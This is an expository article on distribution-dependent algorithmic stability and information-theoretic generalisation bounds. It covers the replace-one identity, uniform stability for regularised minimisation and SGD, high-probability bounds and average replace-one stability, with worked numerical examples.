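# Distribution-dependent algorithmic stability and information-theoretic generalisation bounds

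## The generalisation gap and the replacement of one example

Algorithmic stability is the degree to which a learning algorithm's output stays the same when one of its training examples changes. Statistical learning theorists use it to work out how much a model's training error understates its error on new data. If the output hardly depends on any single example, the model cannot fit that example much better than it fits a new one, so the training error is a fair estimate of the error on new data.

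"Hardly depends" can mean many things. Uniform stability, the best-known version, takes the worst case over all possible datasets. Raginsky, Rakhlin and colleagues (2016), in *Information-theoretic analysis of stability and bias of learning algorithms*, instead measured the dependence with information theory and averaged it over the distribution that produces the data. Under their definition, stability depends on the data source as well as the algorithm, so an algorithm may be stable for some sources but not others.

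### Examples, losses and the gap

An example z is one data point. In supervised learning it is a pair (x, y), such as an image and its label. The training sample S = (Z_1, ..., Z_n) consists of n examples drawn independently from a probability distribution μ, which is unknown to whoever runs the algorithm. The algorithm uses S to compute an output W, which might be a classifier, a vector of network weights or a set of cluster centres. Each possible value w of the output is a hypothesis.

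Many algorithms use randomness, for instance in the starting weights or in added noise, so two runs on the same data can produce different outputs. An algorithm is therefore described in general by a conditional distribution of W given S, which specifies how probable each output is for each dataset. A deterministic algorithm is the special case where, for each dataset, one hypothesis has all the probability.

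A loss function ℓ(w, z) scores hypothesis w on example z, and lower is better. For classification the usual choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; for regression it is the squared error. Two averages of the loss matter:

L_μ(w) = E[ℓ(w, Z)], where Z is a fresh draw from μ (the loss on new data)

L_S(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(w, Z_i) (the training loss)

If w is fixed in advance, the expected value of L_S(w) equals L_μ(w). This equality can fail for W, because W depends on the same examples used to compute its training loss. *Stability Results in Learning Theory* (Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio, 2005) gives an extreme example. Inputs are uniform on [0, 1], every true label is 1, and the algorithm outputs a rule that predicts 1 at the training inputs and 0 everywhere else. The rule's training loss is 0 and its loss on new data is 1, however large the sample.

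The generalisation gap is the expected size of this discrepancy, with the expectation over both the sample and the algorithm's own randomness:

gap = E[L_μ(W) − L_S(W)]

A small gap does not make a good model. An algorithm that outputs the same hypothesis whatever the data has a gap of exactly zero and may predict terribly. In his lectures, Raginsky (2019), in *Information, Concentration, and Learning*, separates the two issues. Let w_opt be the hypothesis with the lowest loss on new data. Then

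E[L_μ(W)] − L_μ(w_opt) = gap + E[L_S(W) − L_S(w_opt)]

The last term compares the two hypotheses on the training data. This term is never positive for an algorithm that minimises training loss, so a bound on the gap also bounds how far the algorithm falls short of the best available hypothesis.

The classical way to control the gap ignores the algorithm and bounds the largest difference between L_S(w) and L_μ(w) over all hypotheses w. This works when the set of hypotheses is not too rich, and typically gives a bound of order 1/√n. Raginsky objects that this can be far too pessimistic when the algorithm, with limited computation, never visits most of the set. The constant algorithm is again the clearest case, because it always picks the same hypothesis, so the richness of the set doesn't affect its gap.

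### Replacing one example

Stability arguments start from the algorithm instead. For each position i, take a fresh draw Z_i' from μ, independent of S and W. Let S^(i) be the sample S with Z_i' in place of Z_i, and let W^(i) be the algorithm's output on S^(i). Nobody has to collect the extra examples. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call them a ghost sample, a device for the analysis only. With this notation the gap has an exact expression:

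gap = (1/n) Σ_i E[ℓ(W, Z_i') − ℓ(W^(i), Z_i')]

The proof takes four steps.

First, Z_i' was not used to produce W, so the expected loss of W on Z_i' equals its expected loss on new data: E[L_μ(W)] = E[ℓ(W, Z_i')] for every i, and hence also for the average over i.

Second, the expected training loss is (1/n) Σ_i E[ℓ(W, Z_i)] by definition. Subtracting gives

gap = (1/n) Σ_i E[ℓ(W, Z_i') − ℓ(W, Z_i)]

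Third, Z_i and Z_i' can exchange names. Together with the other n − 1 examples they form a list of n + 1 independent draws from the same μ, and swapping two entries of such a list leaves its joint distribution unchanged. The swap turns S into S^(i), W into W^(i) and Z_i into Z_i'. The pair (W, Z_i) therefore has the same distribution as the pair (W^(i), Z_i'). In words, each pair consists of an output and an example that went into it at position i. It follows that

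E[ℓ(W, Z_i)] = E[ℓ(W^(i), Z_i')]

Fourth, put the right-hand side of this equation into the expression for the gap. That is the identity.

The argument requires only that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the expected losses are finite. It does not require a bounded loss, convexity or a restricted set of hypotheses. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved the result for deterministic algorithms that are symmetric, meaning that they ignore the order of the examples. For these algorithms all n terms are equal, so a single i is enough. Averaging over i extends the result to algorithms that depend on order, such as those that make one pass through the data. For a randomised algorithm, the result holds whether or not the two runs share their random numbers, because W and W^(i) enter through separate expectations.

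A small calculation illustrates the identity. Let W be the fraction of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, with heads scored as 1 and tails as 0, and let the loss be the squared loss (w − z)². The expected loss on a new toss is 0.275, of which 0.25 comes from the coin's variance and 0.025 from the error in W. The expected training loss is only 0.225, because W is the mean of the tosses it is scored on, so the gap is 0.05. Replacing one toss with a fresh one moves W by at most 0.1, and any movement is towards the fresh toss. The expected loss on that toss drops from 0.275 to 0.225, which is also a difference of 0.05.

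Hardt and Recht point out that the right-hand side of the identity is both the algorithm's average sensitivity to a change in one example and the difference in loss between an example outside the training sample and the same example inside it. The second reading holds because Z_i' is new to W but belongs to the data used to train W^(i). The expected generalisation gap therefore exactly equals this average sensitivity.

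The kind of stability matters, though, because the identity involves the loss only at the swapped example. A learner can look very stable by other measures while its gap is large. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, built such a learner on the interval [0, 1]. Its rule copies the label of the nearest training point if that point lies within a distance d(n), and answers 1 otherwise, where d(n) shrinks faster than 1/n. Swapping one example alters the rule only near the old and new training points, on a region of length at most 4d(n), so the error rate on new data barely changes. Yet the rule fits every training label, and its gap approaches the error rate of a rule that always answers 1.

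The differences in the identity are also signed. Replacing an example may lower the loss at that example for some samples and raise it for others, and these changes can cancel. The gap can therefore be zero even when the replacement changes the output considerably. Most definitions of stability prevent this cancellation by taking absolute values, a worst case, or a distance between outputs, so they give an upper bound on the gap instead of an equality.

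### How the definitions multiplied

The first results concerned a different estimate of error, the deleted or leave-one-out estimate: remove one example, train on the rest, test on the removed example, and repeat for all n. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, proved that for rules that classify a point from its k nearest neighbours, the mean-square error of this estimate is at most A/n, where A depends only on k and the number of classes. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, made the role of stability explicit: for any symmetric rule, the mean-square error is at most 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that removing one example changes the decision at a new point. Kearns and Ron (1997; journal version 1999), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check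 Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, named this property hypothesis stability and added a weaker one, error stability, under which the output may change as long as its error rate does not change much. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) introduced uniform stability, a much stronger condition that many regularised methods nevertheless satisfy. In the same year, Kutin and Niyogi mapped the implications among twelve notions of stability. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, extended the theory from deterministic to randomised algorithms. Raginsky and colleagues (2016) proved bounds based on the information that the output carries about one example when all the others are known; the sum of these terms over the sample is the erasure information. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning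 algorithms*, used the information that the output carries about the sample as a whole.

### Measuring dependence with information

The information-based definitions use a few standard quantities, which Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) set out in full in *Generalization Bounds*. Logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q:

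D(P||Q) = E_P[log(P/Q)]

The divergence D(P||Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the log of the outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero only if P and Q are equal. If P is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q is a fair coin, then D(P||Q) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.368. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.511, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite whenever an outcome has positive probability under P and zero probability under Q.

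The mutual information I(X;Y) measures the dependence between two random quantities X and Y. It is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same marginals. It is zero only when X and Y are independent. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of X that noise flips one time in ten. Knowing X changes the distribution of Y from 50/50 to 90/10, so I(X;Y) is again 0.368 nats. A perfect copy would give 0.693 nats.

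Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|V), measures the average dependence between X and Y once V is known. It can exceed the unconditional value, I(X;Y). For example, take two independent fair bits X_1 and X_2, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. X_1 alone gives no information about Y, so I(X_1;Y) = 0, but it determines Y once X_2 is known, so I(X_1;Y|X_2) = 0.693 nats. Similarly, a learning algorithm's output may give no information about one example unless all the others are known.

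The chain rule splits the information in several variables into a sum:

I(X_1, X_2; Y) = I(X_1; Y) + I(X_2; Y | X_1)

For the two bits, the chain rule gives 0.693 = 0 + 0.693. For a training sample, it splits I(S;W) into n terms, one per example, each conditional on the examples before it.

The data-processing inequality states that further processing cannot create information. If V depends on X only through Y, then I(X;V) ≤ I(X;Y). If the noisy copy Y passes through the same noise again, the result V differs from X with probability 0.18, which reduces the information from 0.368 to about 0.222 nats. Likewise, rounding the weights of a trained model cannot increase the information they contain about the training data.

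Finally, the bounds need some control over how widely the loss fluctuates. A random variable U is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² if, for every real λ,

log E[exp(λ(U − E[U]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

This condition keeps the tails of U at least as light as those of a Gaussian with variance σ², which satisfies it with equality. By Hoeffding's lemma, any variable confined to an interval [a, b] satisfies the condition with σ² = (b − a)²/4, so a loss between 0 and 1 has σ² = 1/4. For a 0–1 loss that equals 1 with probability 1/2, the left side at λ = 2 is about 0.434 and the right side is 0.5.

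Averaging n independent losses divides the sub-Gaussian parameter σ² by n. For a fixed hypothesis, the probability that the training loss is at least t below the loss on new data is therefore at most exp(−nt²/(2σ²)). With 100 examples, a loss in [0, 1] and t = 0.1, this bound is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. The calculation requires the hypothesis to be chosen independently of the sample. For the rule that stores its training inputs and answers 0 elsewhere, the training loss is 1 below the loss on new data for every sample.

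## The worst-case view: uniform stability

Uniform stability excludes rules that store their training inputs, because swapping one stored input changes the loss there from 0 to 1. Let s be any dataset of n examples, s^(i) the same dataset with z_i' in place of z_i, and A(s) the output of a deterministic algorithm run on s. The algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if

sup_s sup_i sup_{z_i'} sup_z |ℓ(A(s), z) − ℓ(A(s^(i)), z)| ≤ γ

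The suprema take the worst case over the dataset s, the position i of the swap, the replacement z_i' and the example z used to compare the two outputs. The dataset and examples need not resemble anything μ would produce. Bousquet and Elisseeff originally defined stability by removing an example instead of replacing it. A replacement is a removal followed by an insertion, so an algorithm whose loss changes by at most β under removal is 2β-uniformly stable under replacement. For randomised algorithms, Raginsky averages each loss over the algorithm's randomness before comparing the two datasets.

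The replace-one identity expresses the generalisation gap as an average of differences in expected loss between two datasets that differ in one example. Under uniform stability, each difference is at most γ in size, so the gap is too.

The main advantage of uniform stability is that its definition does not involve the distribution μ. Someone who knows the training objective or the update rule can derive γ before collecting any data, and the resulting bound holds for any distribution of independent examples. Uniform stability also bounds the generalisation gap on the particular dataset drawn, with high probability, which weaker notions of stability often do not.

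Uniform stability is useful only if the loss can change by small amounts. With the 0–1 loss, a deterministic classifier's loss at a point either stays the same or changes by 1, so γ is 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if swapping a training example never changes a prediction. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by giving the classifier a real-valued output and using a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the output moves to the correct side. Randomised classifiers also avoid it, because their expected 0–1 loss can change by a small amount.

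### Regularised risk minimisation

Many standard methods, including ridge regression and support vector machines, minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large weights:

F_s(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(w, z_i) + (λ/2)||w||²

Suppose the loss is convex in w and L-Lipschitz, meaning that |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(v, z)| ≤ L||w − v|| for every example z. Let w minimise F_s and let v minimise F_s', where s' is the dataset s^(i). The stability bound follows in four steps.

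First, the penalty makes each objective curve upwards around its minimum. Moving from the minimiser to any other point raises the objective by at least λ/2 times the squared distance, so

F_s(v) − F_s(w) ≥ (λ/2)||v − w||² and F_s'(w) − F_s'(v) ≥ (λ/2)||v − w||²

Second, add the two inequalities. The penalties and the n − 1 shared examples cancel, and only the swapped examples remain:

(1/n)[ℓ(v, z_i) − ℓ(w, z_i) + ℓ(w, z_i') − ℓ(v, z_i')] ≥ λ||v − w||²

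Third, the Lipschitz condition limits the left side to (2L/n)||v − w||. Dividing by λ||v − w|| gives ||v − w|| ≤ 2L/(λn).

Fourth, apply the Lipschitz condition again, this time at an arbitrary test example. The loss there changes by at most L times the distance between the outputs, so

γ ≤ 2L²/(λn)

With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, γ is at most 0.002. This bound does not depend on the number of weights. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem for removing one training example gives half this bound after rescaling their penalty, λ||w||², to match the one used here.

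A larger λ gives more stability but pulls the weights towards zero, which can raise the training loss. Suppose L = 1 and the output is compared with the best hypothesis of norm at most 1. The penalty adds at most λ/2 to the expected loss, and the generalisation gap adds at most 2/(λn). Their sum is smallest at λ = 2/√n, where each is 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, this gives λ = 0.02, γ = 0.01 and an expected loss on new data within 0.02 of the best hypothesis's. This choice of λ gives a stability of about 1/√n, well above 1/n, and the early high-probability bounds failed at that level.

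### Stochastic gradient descent

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) proved stability for stochastic gradient descent, which need not reach a minimum. At step t, the algorithm picks a training example at random, computes the gradient of its loss, and moves the weights a small step of size η_t in the opposite direction.

Their argument runs the algorithm on s and on s^(i) side by side, from the same starting weights and with the same random choice of positions. At most steps both runs pick a position where the datasets agree. If the loss is convex and its gradient changes smoothly, a small enough step on the same example never pushes the two weight vectors further apart. With probability 1/n, the runs pick position i and use different examples. Each gradient has length at most L, so the distance between the runs grows by at most 2Lη_t. Adding up the expected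 growth and converting distance to loss with the Lipschitz condition gives

γ ≤ (2L²/n) Σ_t η_t

For L = 1, 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps of size 0.001, the step sizes sum to 10 and γ is at most 0.002, the same bound as for regularised minimisation with λ = 0.1. The sum of the step sizes corresponds to 1/λ, so stopping early has the same effect on the bound as a heavier penalty. Feldman and Vondrák (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that limiting the sum also limits how low the training loss can go. This is a drawback similar to that of a heavier penalty.

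This proof relies on convexity. Without it, a step on a shared example can increase the distance between the runs by a factor slightly above 1, and these factors multiply over many steps. Hardt, Recht and Singer nevertheless conjectured that stability could help explain generalisation in deep networks. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), however, describes uniform stability as potentially too strong for large nonconvex models.

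### From the expected gap to the gap on one dataset

A user with one dataset cares about the realised gap, L_μ(W) − L_S(W), on that dataset. This gap can be large even when the expected gap is small, because large positive and negative values can cancel in the average. The results below assume a deterministic algorithm and a loss in [0, 1], and hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample.

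Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof relies on McDiarmid's inequality: a function of independent variables stays close to its mean if changing any one variable can only move it a little. Swapping one example moves the loss on new data by at most γ and the training loss by at most γ + 1/n. The realised gap therefore moves by at most 2γ + 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality gives

realised gap ≤ γ + (2γn + 1)√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

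The stability term is of order γ√(n log(1/δ)), a factor √n larger than the bound on the expected gap. It still shrinks as 1/√n when γ is of order 1/n, but when γ = 1/√n, the level that balanced the penalty against the gap, the bound stays constant as n grows.

Feldman and Vondrák reduced the stability term to √(γ log(1/δ)) with a thought experiment. If a large gap occurs with probability δ, then at least one of roughly 1/δ independent datasets would probably have such a gap. A randomised selection rule from differential privacy can pick a dataset whose gap is close to the largest, while keeping the combined procedure of training and selection stable. The expected gap of the selected dataset is therefore small, so large gaps must be rare. They also bounded the mean square of the realised gap by 16γ² + 2/n, which suggested that the right dependence on γ was linear. In a second paper, *High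 probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), they obtained a nearly linear term, γ log n · log(n/δ).

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, simplified the proof and made clear where McDiarmid's inequality is wasteful. Up to an error of 2γ, the realised gap is an average of n terms g_1, ..., g_n, where

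g_i = E over Z_i' of [L_μ(W^(i)) − ℓ(W^(i), Z_i)]

W^(i) was trained without Z_i, so g_i has mean zero once the other examples are fixed. Swapping one of those other examples moves g_i by at most 2γ, so E[g_i g_j] is at most 4γ² for i ≠ j. Squaring the average of the g_i gives about n² such products, divided by n², so the dependence between terms adds at most 2γ to the root mean square of the gap. The classical proof would give the same stability term even if all n terms were perfectly correlated. To control rare large deviations as well, Bousquet and colleagues split the sample into nested blocks, each half the size of the one above. Each of the log₂ n levels contributes a term of order γ log(1/δ), so the total is of order γ log n · log(1/δ). They asked whether the log n factor could be removed.

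In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the logarithmic factor in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. They first proved the estimate for examples that are independent random signs, handling all the dependence in one step instead of level by level. They then extended it to any distribution by pairing each example with an independent copy and letting a random sign choose between the two.

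| Result | Stability term | Order when γ = 1/√n and δ is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrák | √(γ log(1/δ)) | n^(−1/4) |
| *High probability generalization bounds* | γ log n · log(n/δ) | (log n)²/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ log n · log(1/δ) | (log n)/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ log(1/δ) | 1/√n |

The table omits constant factors and the sampling term √(log(1/δ)/n). All five bounds include this term, which remains even for an algorithm that ignores its data.

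The constants matter at ordinary sample sizes. For γ = 0.002, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound is 0.62, while the August 2026 bound, with its published constants, is worse at about 0.91. Feldman and Vondrák's bound on the mean square, combined with Chebyshev's inequality, gives the best figure, 0.16. The August 2026 bound compares better as n grows. With γ = 1/√n and a million examples, it is about 0.42, while Bousquet and Elisseeff's is about 3, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

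Lower bounds show how much the upper bounds could still be improved. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, built stable learners whose gap is of order γ + 1/√n with constant probability. That left open whether the factor log(1/δ) on γ was necessary for rarer events. Bousquet and colleagues had found functions that needed it, but the range of those functions grew with n, so they could not come from a learner with a bounded loss. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed such a learner. Its inputs contain exponentially many random signs in n. The learner reacts to a sign only if its total over the training sample is extremely lopsided, and swapping one training example changes the reaction by at most γ. On rare samples, one sign's total crosses this threshold by chance. The learner then uses a pattern that is present in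 the training data but absent from new data, and the gap reaches order γ log(1/δ).

In a separate paper, *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026), Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gave a different proof of the upper bound and their own matching lower bound. Up to constants, the worst realised gap that a γ-uniformly stable algorithm can have at confidence level 1 − δ is now known:

min{1, γ log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n)}

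Their theorem covers quantities with values in a Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles and may have infinitely many dimensions. It therefore applies to gradients as well as losses, with constants that do not depend on the dimension. For losses, it also replaces the range in the sampling term with the variance of the trained model's loss on new data. If that loss averages 0.01, its variance is below 0.01, and the main part of the sampling term shrinks to about a tenth of its previous size.

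The same paper settles a question from 2009 about λ-strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as the penalty above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had shown that minimising the training loss for such losses comes within order L²/(λn) of the best possible loss on new data, but only in expectation. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved a bound of order L² log(1/δ)/(λn) with probability 1 − δ, without assuming smooth losses. Their general concentration theorem assumes stability, so finding γ for a particular algorithm still requires an argument like the two above.

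The optimality also concerns the worst learner, and Dewasurendra's learner is contrived. It rules out a better general theorem that uses only γ and the range of the loss. A sharper guarantee for a specific algorithm has to use something else, such as the curvature of the objective, added randomness, or how the algorithm behaves on the data it is likely to receive.

### Worst-case conditions on the output distribution

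Uniform stability compares losses, so an algorithm may satisfy it for one loss function and not for another. Two related conditions directly compare the distributions of the algorithm's output, in the worst case over all pairs of datasets s and s' that differ in one example.

Differential privacy began as a way to protect the people whose records make up a dataset. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set R of possible outputs,

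P(W ∈ R | S = s) ≤ e^ε P(W ∈ R | S = s') + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for exceptions, unrelated to the confidence level in the earlier bounds. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record raises the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%. Someone who sees the output therefore learns little about whether a given record was in the data.

KL-stability limits an average of the log-ratio of probabilities instead of its largest value. An algorithm is ε-KL-stable if, for all such pairs,

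D(P_{W|S=s} || P_{W|S=s'}) ≤ ε

This is Raginsky's scaling. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2021) uses 2ε² on the right-hand side, so that ε matches the differential privacy parameter. With that scaling, (ε, 0)-differential privacy with ε ≤ 1 implies ε-KL-stability.

For example, suppose an algorithm outputs the fraction of heads in 100 coin tosses plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. Changing one toss shifts the mean of the output by at most 0.01. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared difference between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is at most 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005, so the algorithm is 0.005-KL-stable. It is not (ε, 0)-differentially private for any finite ε, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the tails.

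Both conditions imply uniform stability for every loss in [0, 1]. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the expected loss changes by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Under ε-KL-stability, it changes by at most √(ε/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability in terms of the KL divergence. For the noisy coin average, the KL-stability bound is 0.05. Bassily and colleagues also show that both conditions still hold after any further processing of the output that does not use the data again. KL-stability also implies that the algorithm is information-stable with respect to every μ.

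The converse is false. Regularised minimisation with γ = 0.002 is deterministic, so if swapping one training example changes its weights at all, even in the tenth decimal place, the two output distributions have no outcome in common and their KL divergence is infinite.

### Likely and unlikely datasets

The main objection to all these worst-case conditions is that they give a dataset that almost never occurs the same weight as a typical one. A single bad dataset can determine γ even if its probability under μ is so small that it contributes almost nothing to the expected gap, which is an average over samples from μ.

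A nearest-neighbour classifier can be stable on average and still have the worst possible uniform stability constant. Suppose it takes a majority vote among the 101 training points closest to the input. For some datasets, the vote at some input is 51 to 50, and replacing one training point can reverse the prediction there, so γ = 1 for the 0–1 loss. A learner that outputs the majority label of the whole sample has the same problem when the vote is nearly tied. Yet Bousquet and Elisseeff quote a bound of (4/n)√(k/(2π)) on the average change in a k-nearest-neighbour rule's loss at a fresh point when one example is removed. This bound holds for any μ and equals 0.0016 when k = 101 and n = 10,000.

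The same problem can arise in the constants of a stability bound. For a linear model with absolute error, the Lipschitz constant L is the largest possible length of an input vector. If nearly all inputs have length at most 1 but the domain allows length 100, L² rises from 1 to 10,000 and the bound of 0.002 becomes 20. Evidence that long inputs are rare cannot lower the bound, because the definition of uniform stability does not depend on how likely each input is.

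A defender of uniform stability can reply that μ is unknown, so nobody can be sure that the bad datasets are rare, and a guarantee that assumes they are may not hold. In practice, it is often possible to restore the bound of 0.002 by rescaling every input longer than 1 to length 1. This changes the algorithm, which can no longer distinguish between inputs of length 1 or more that point in the same direction.

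## The averaging view: change in loss under a fresh draw

A rare bad dataset matters much less if the definition of stability averages over datasets drawn from μ, because the dataset then counts only in proportion to its probability. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, built such a definition. An algorithm is average replace-one stable under μ, with rate ε(n), if

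|(1/n) Σ_i E[ℓ(W, Z_i') − ℓ(W^(i), Z_i')]| ≤ ε(n)

The sample S and the replacement Z_i' both come from μ, and Z_i' is also the test example. The rate ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows. If the same rate holds for every μ, the algorithm is universally stable.

### A majority vote among 101 labels

Suppose each example is a label, 0 or 1, and the algorithm outputs the more common label in a sample of 101 examples. The loss is 1 if the output differs from the test label and 0 otherwise.

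As with the nearest-neighbour vote, one swap can reverse a 51–50 split, so the uniform stability constant γ is 1 for every μ.

The average is very different. A swap at position i can flip the output only if the other 100 labels split 50–50, so that the remaining label decides the vote. In that case W equals Z_i and W^(i) equals Z_i'. If those two labels differ, W is wrong about Z_i' and W^(i) is right, so the change in loss is 1. In all other cases it is 0. The gap is therefore the probability that a fresh draw flips the output:

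gap = C(100, 50) p^50 (1 − p)^50 × 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the label 1, and C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose which 50 of the 100 labels are ones. The last factor is the probability that Z_i and Z_i' differ.

For fair labels, p = 0.5, a tie has probability 0.0796 and the gap is half that, 0.0398. Direct calculation gives the same gap, with an expected loss of 0.5 on a new label and 0.4602 on the training labels. For p = 0.9, a tie has probability 5.2 × 10^-24 and the gap is about 10^-24. As the sample grows, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√(2πn) for fair labels and exponentially for any other p, while γ stays at 1 for all odd n.

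### Signed and absolute changes

By the replace-one identity, the left side of the definition equals the absolute value of the gap. Average replace-one stability with rate ε(n) is therefore equivalent to the gap being at most ε(n) in absolute value, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove in a lemma. Because this stability condition restates the gap, it cannot explain it. Estimating the stability by experiment means comparing the loss on held-out data with the training loss.

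Taking the absolute value inside the expectation gives a stronger condition, a bound on

(1/n) Σ_i E|ℓ(W, Z_i') − ℓ(W^(i), Z_i')|

For the majority vote the two averages are equal, because the change in loss is never negative. They differ for another rule from the 2010 paper. If the fraction of ones differs from one half by more than √(log 4/(2n)), this rule outputs the more common label. Otherwise it outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. In the second case, replacing a label with its opposite changes the number of ones by one and nearly always flips the output. With 100 fair labels, a fresh draw flips the output about 45.5% of the time, so the average absolute change is about 0.455. Roughly half of those flips make the output match the new label and half make it differ, so they mostly cancel and the gap is only 0.009.

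The gap is small because the rule only chooses between two hypotheses, and 100 labels are enough to estimate the loss of both. Small absolute changes are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a small gap.

The stronger condition is useful because it can be checked without knowing whether the loss rises or falls. If the loss is Lipschitz, it is enough to bound the average distance between W and W^(i). An experimenter can also retrain with one example swapped and record the absolute change in loss, so that rises and falls in different runs don't cancel. Averaging the squared change instead gives more weight to rare, large changes. The square root of that average is never below the average absolute change, and for the majority vote with fair labels it is about 0.2, five times as large.

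Removing examples instead of replacing them rules out cancellation for an exact minimiser of the training loss. If removing z_i led to a hypothesis with a lower loss at z_i, that hypothesis would also be at least as good as the original on the remaining examples. It would then have a lower loss on the full sample, so the original could not have been the minimiser. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this to prove that minimising the training loss succeeds for every μ exactly when the average absolute change under removal shrinks to zero for every μ.

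### What each definition averages and what it maximises

A definition of stability takes either the worst case or an average over each of four things: the dataset, the position of the swap, the replacement and the test example. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) describes an intermediate notion, data-dependent uniform stability, which averages over datasets but keeps the worst replacement and test example. The 2010 paper uses another, uniform replace-one stability, which averages only over positions. The last two columns give the values for the vote among 101 labels.

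| Notion | Dataset | Position | Replacement | Test example | Fair labels | 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | worst | worst | worst | worst | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform replace-one stability | worst | average | worst | worst | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Data-dependent uniform stability | average | worst | worst | worst | 0.0398 | 4.7 × 10^-24 |
| Average absolute change | average | average | fresh draw | the same draw | 0.0398 | 9.4 × 10^-25 |
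| Average replace-one stability (signed) | average | average | fresh draw | the same draw | 0.0398 | 9.4 × 10^-25 |

For an algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, the values never increase from one row to the next. In the majority vote, averaging over datasets produces almost all of the decrease. Also averaging over the replacement and the test label leaves the value for fair labels unchanged and reduces the other value by a factor of five.

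The test example can matter more in other problems. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained a small network on points forming two interleaved crescents in the plane. The loss was most sensitive to a swap at a point far from the data, so the worst-case figure described inputs that would hardly ever occur. But the average has to be taken over the change in loss at the swapped example. Kutin and Niyogi's nearest-point learner is very stable at an independent test example but still has a large generalisation gap, because its loss changes at the swapped example.

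### Stability and learnability

The 2010 paper is mainly about which problems can be learned. A problem consists of a set of hypotheses, a set of possible examples and a bounded loss. It is learnable if some algorithm's expected loss on new data approaches the lowest expected loss of any hypothesis in the set, at a rate that holds for every μ. In classification and regression, a problem is learnable exactly when training losses converge to losses on new data for all hypotheses at once, which is called uniform convergence. Minimising the training loss is then enough to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that, in general, a problem can be learnable without uniform convergence, and even when minimising the training loss fails.

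In their counterexample, the hypotheses are vectors of length at most 1. Each example switches each coordinate on or off by a separate fair coin toss, and the loss is the length of the vector after the switched-off coordinates are set to 0. The zero vector has loss 0. With 10 examples and 1,024 coordinates, there is a 63% chance that some coordinate is off in all ten. The unit vector along that coordinate also has a training loss of 0, but its expected loss on new data is 0.5. With infinitely many coordinates, such a vector exists almost surely for every sample size. Adding a small term to the loss gives the training loss a unique minimiser, whose loss on new data is at least 0.5, while the best hypothesis has a loss of at most 0.01.

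Yet the problem is learnable. The loss is convex and Lipschitz, so it is enough to minimise the training loss plus a suitable penalty on the squared length. Stochastic gradient descent also works, and *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (Sridharan, 2012) gives a rate of order 1/√n for it.

The general theorem puts stability in the place of uniform convergence. Call an algorithm a near-minimiser if its expected training loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most ε_train(n), which shrinks to zero. The loss on new data exceeds the best by the gap plus a difference in training losses, so a near-minimiser that is average replace-one stable satisfies

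E[L_μ(W)] − L_μ(w_opt) ≤ ε(n) + ε_train(n)

For near-minimisers, the signed average also controls the average size of the realised gap, E|L_μ(W) − L_S(W)|, up to terms of order ε_train(n) and 1/√n. The training loss of a near-minimiser cannot be far above that of w_opt, which is close to L_μ(w_opt). Since L_μ(w_opt) ≤ L_μ(W), the realised gap cannot be far below zero, so negative values can cancel little of the positive ones in the average.

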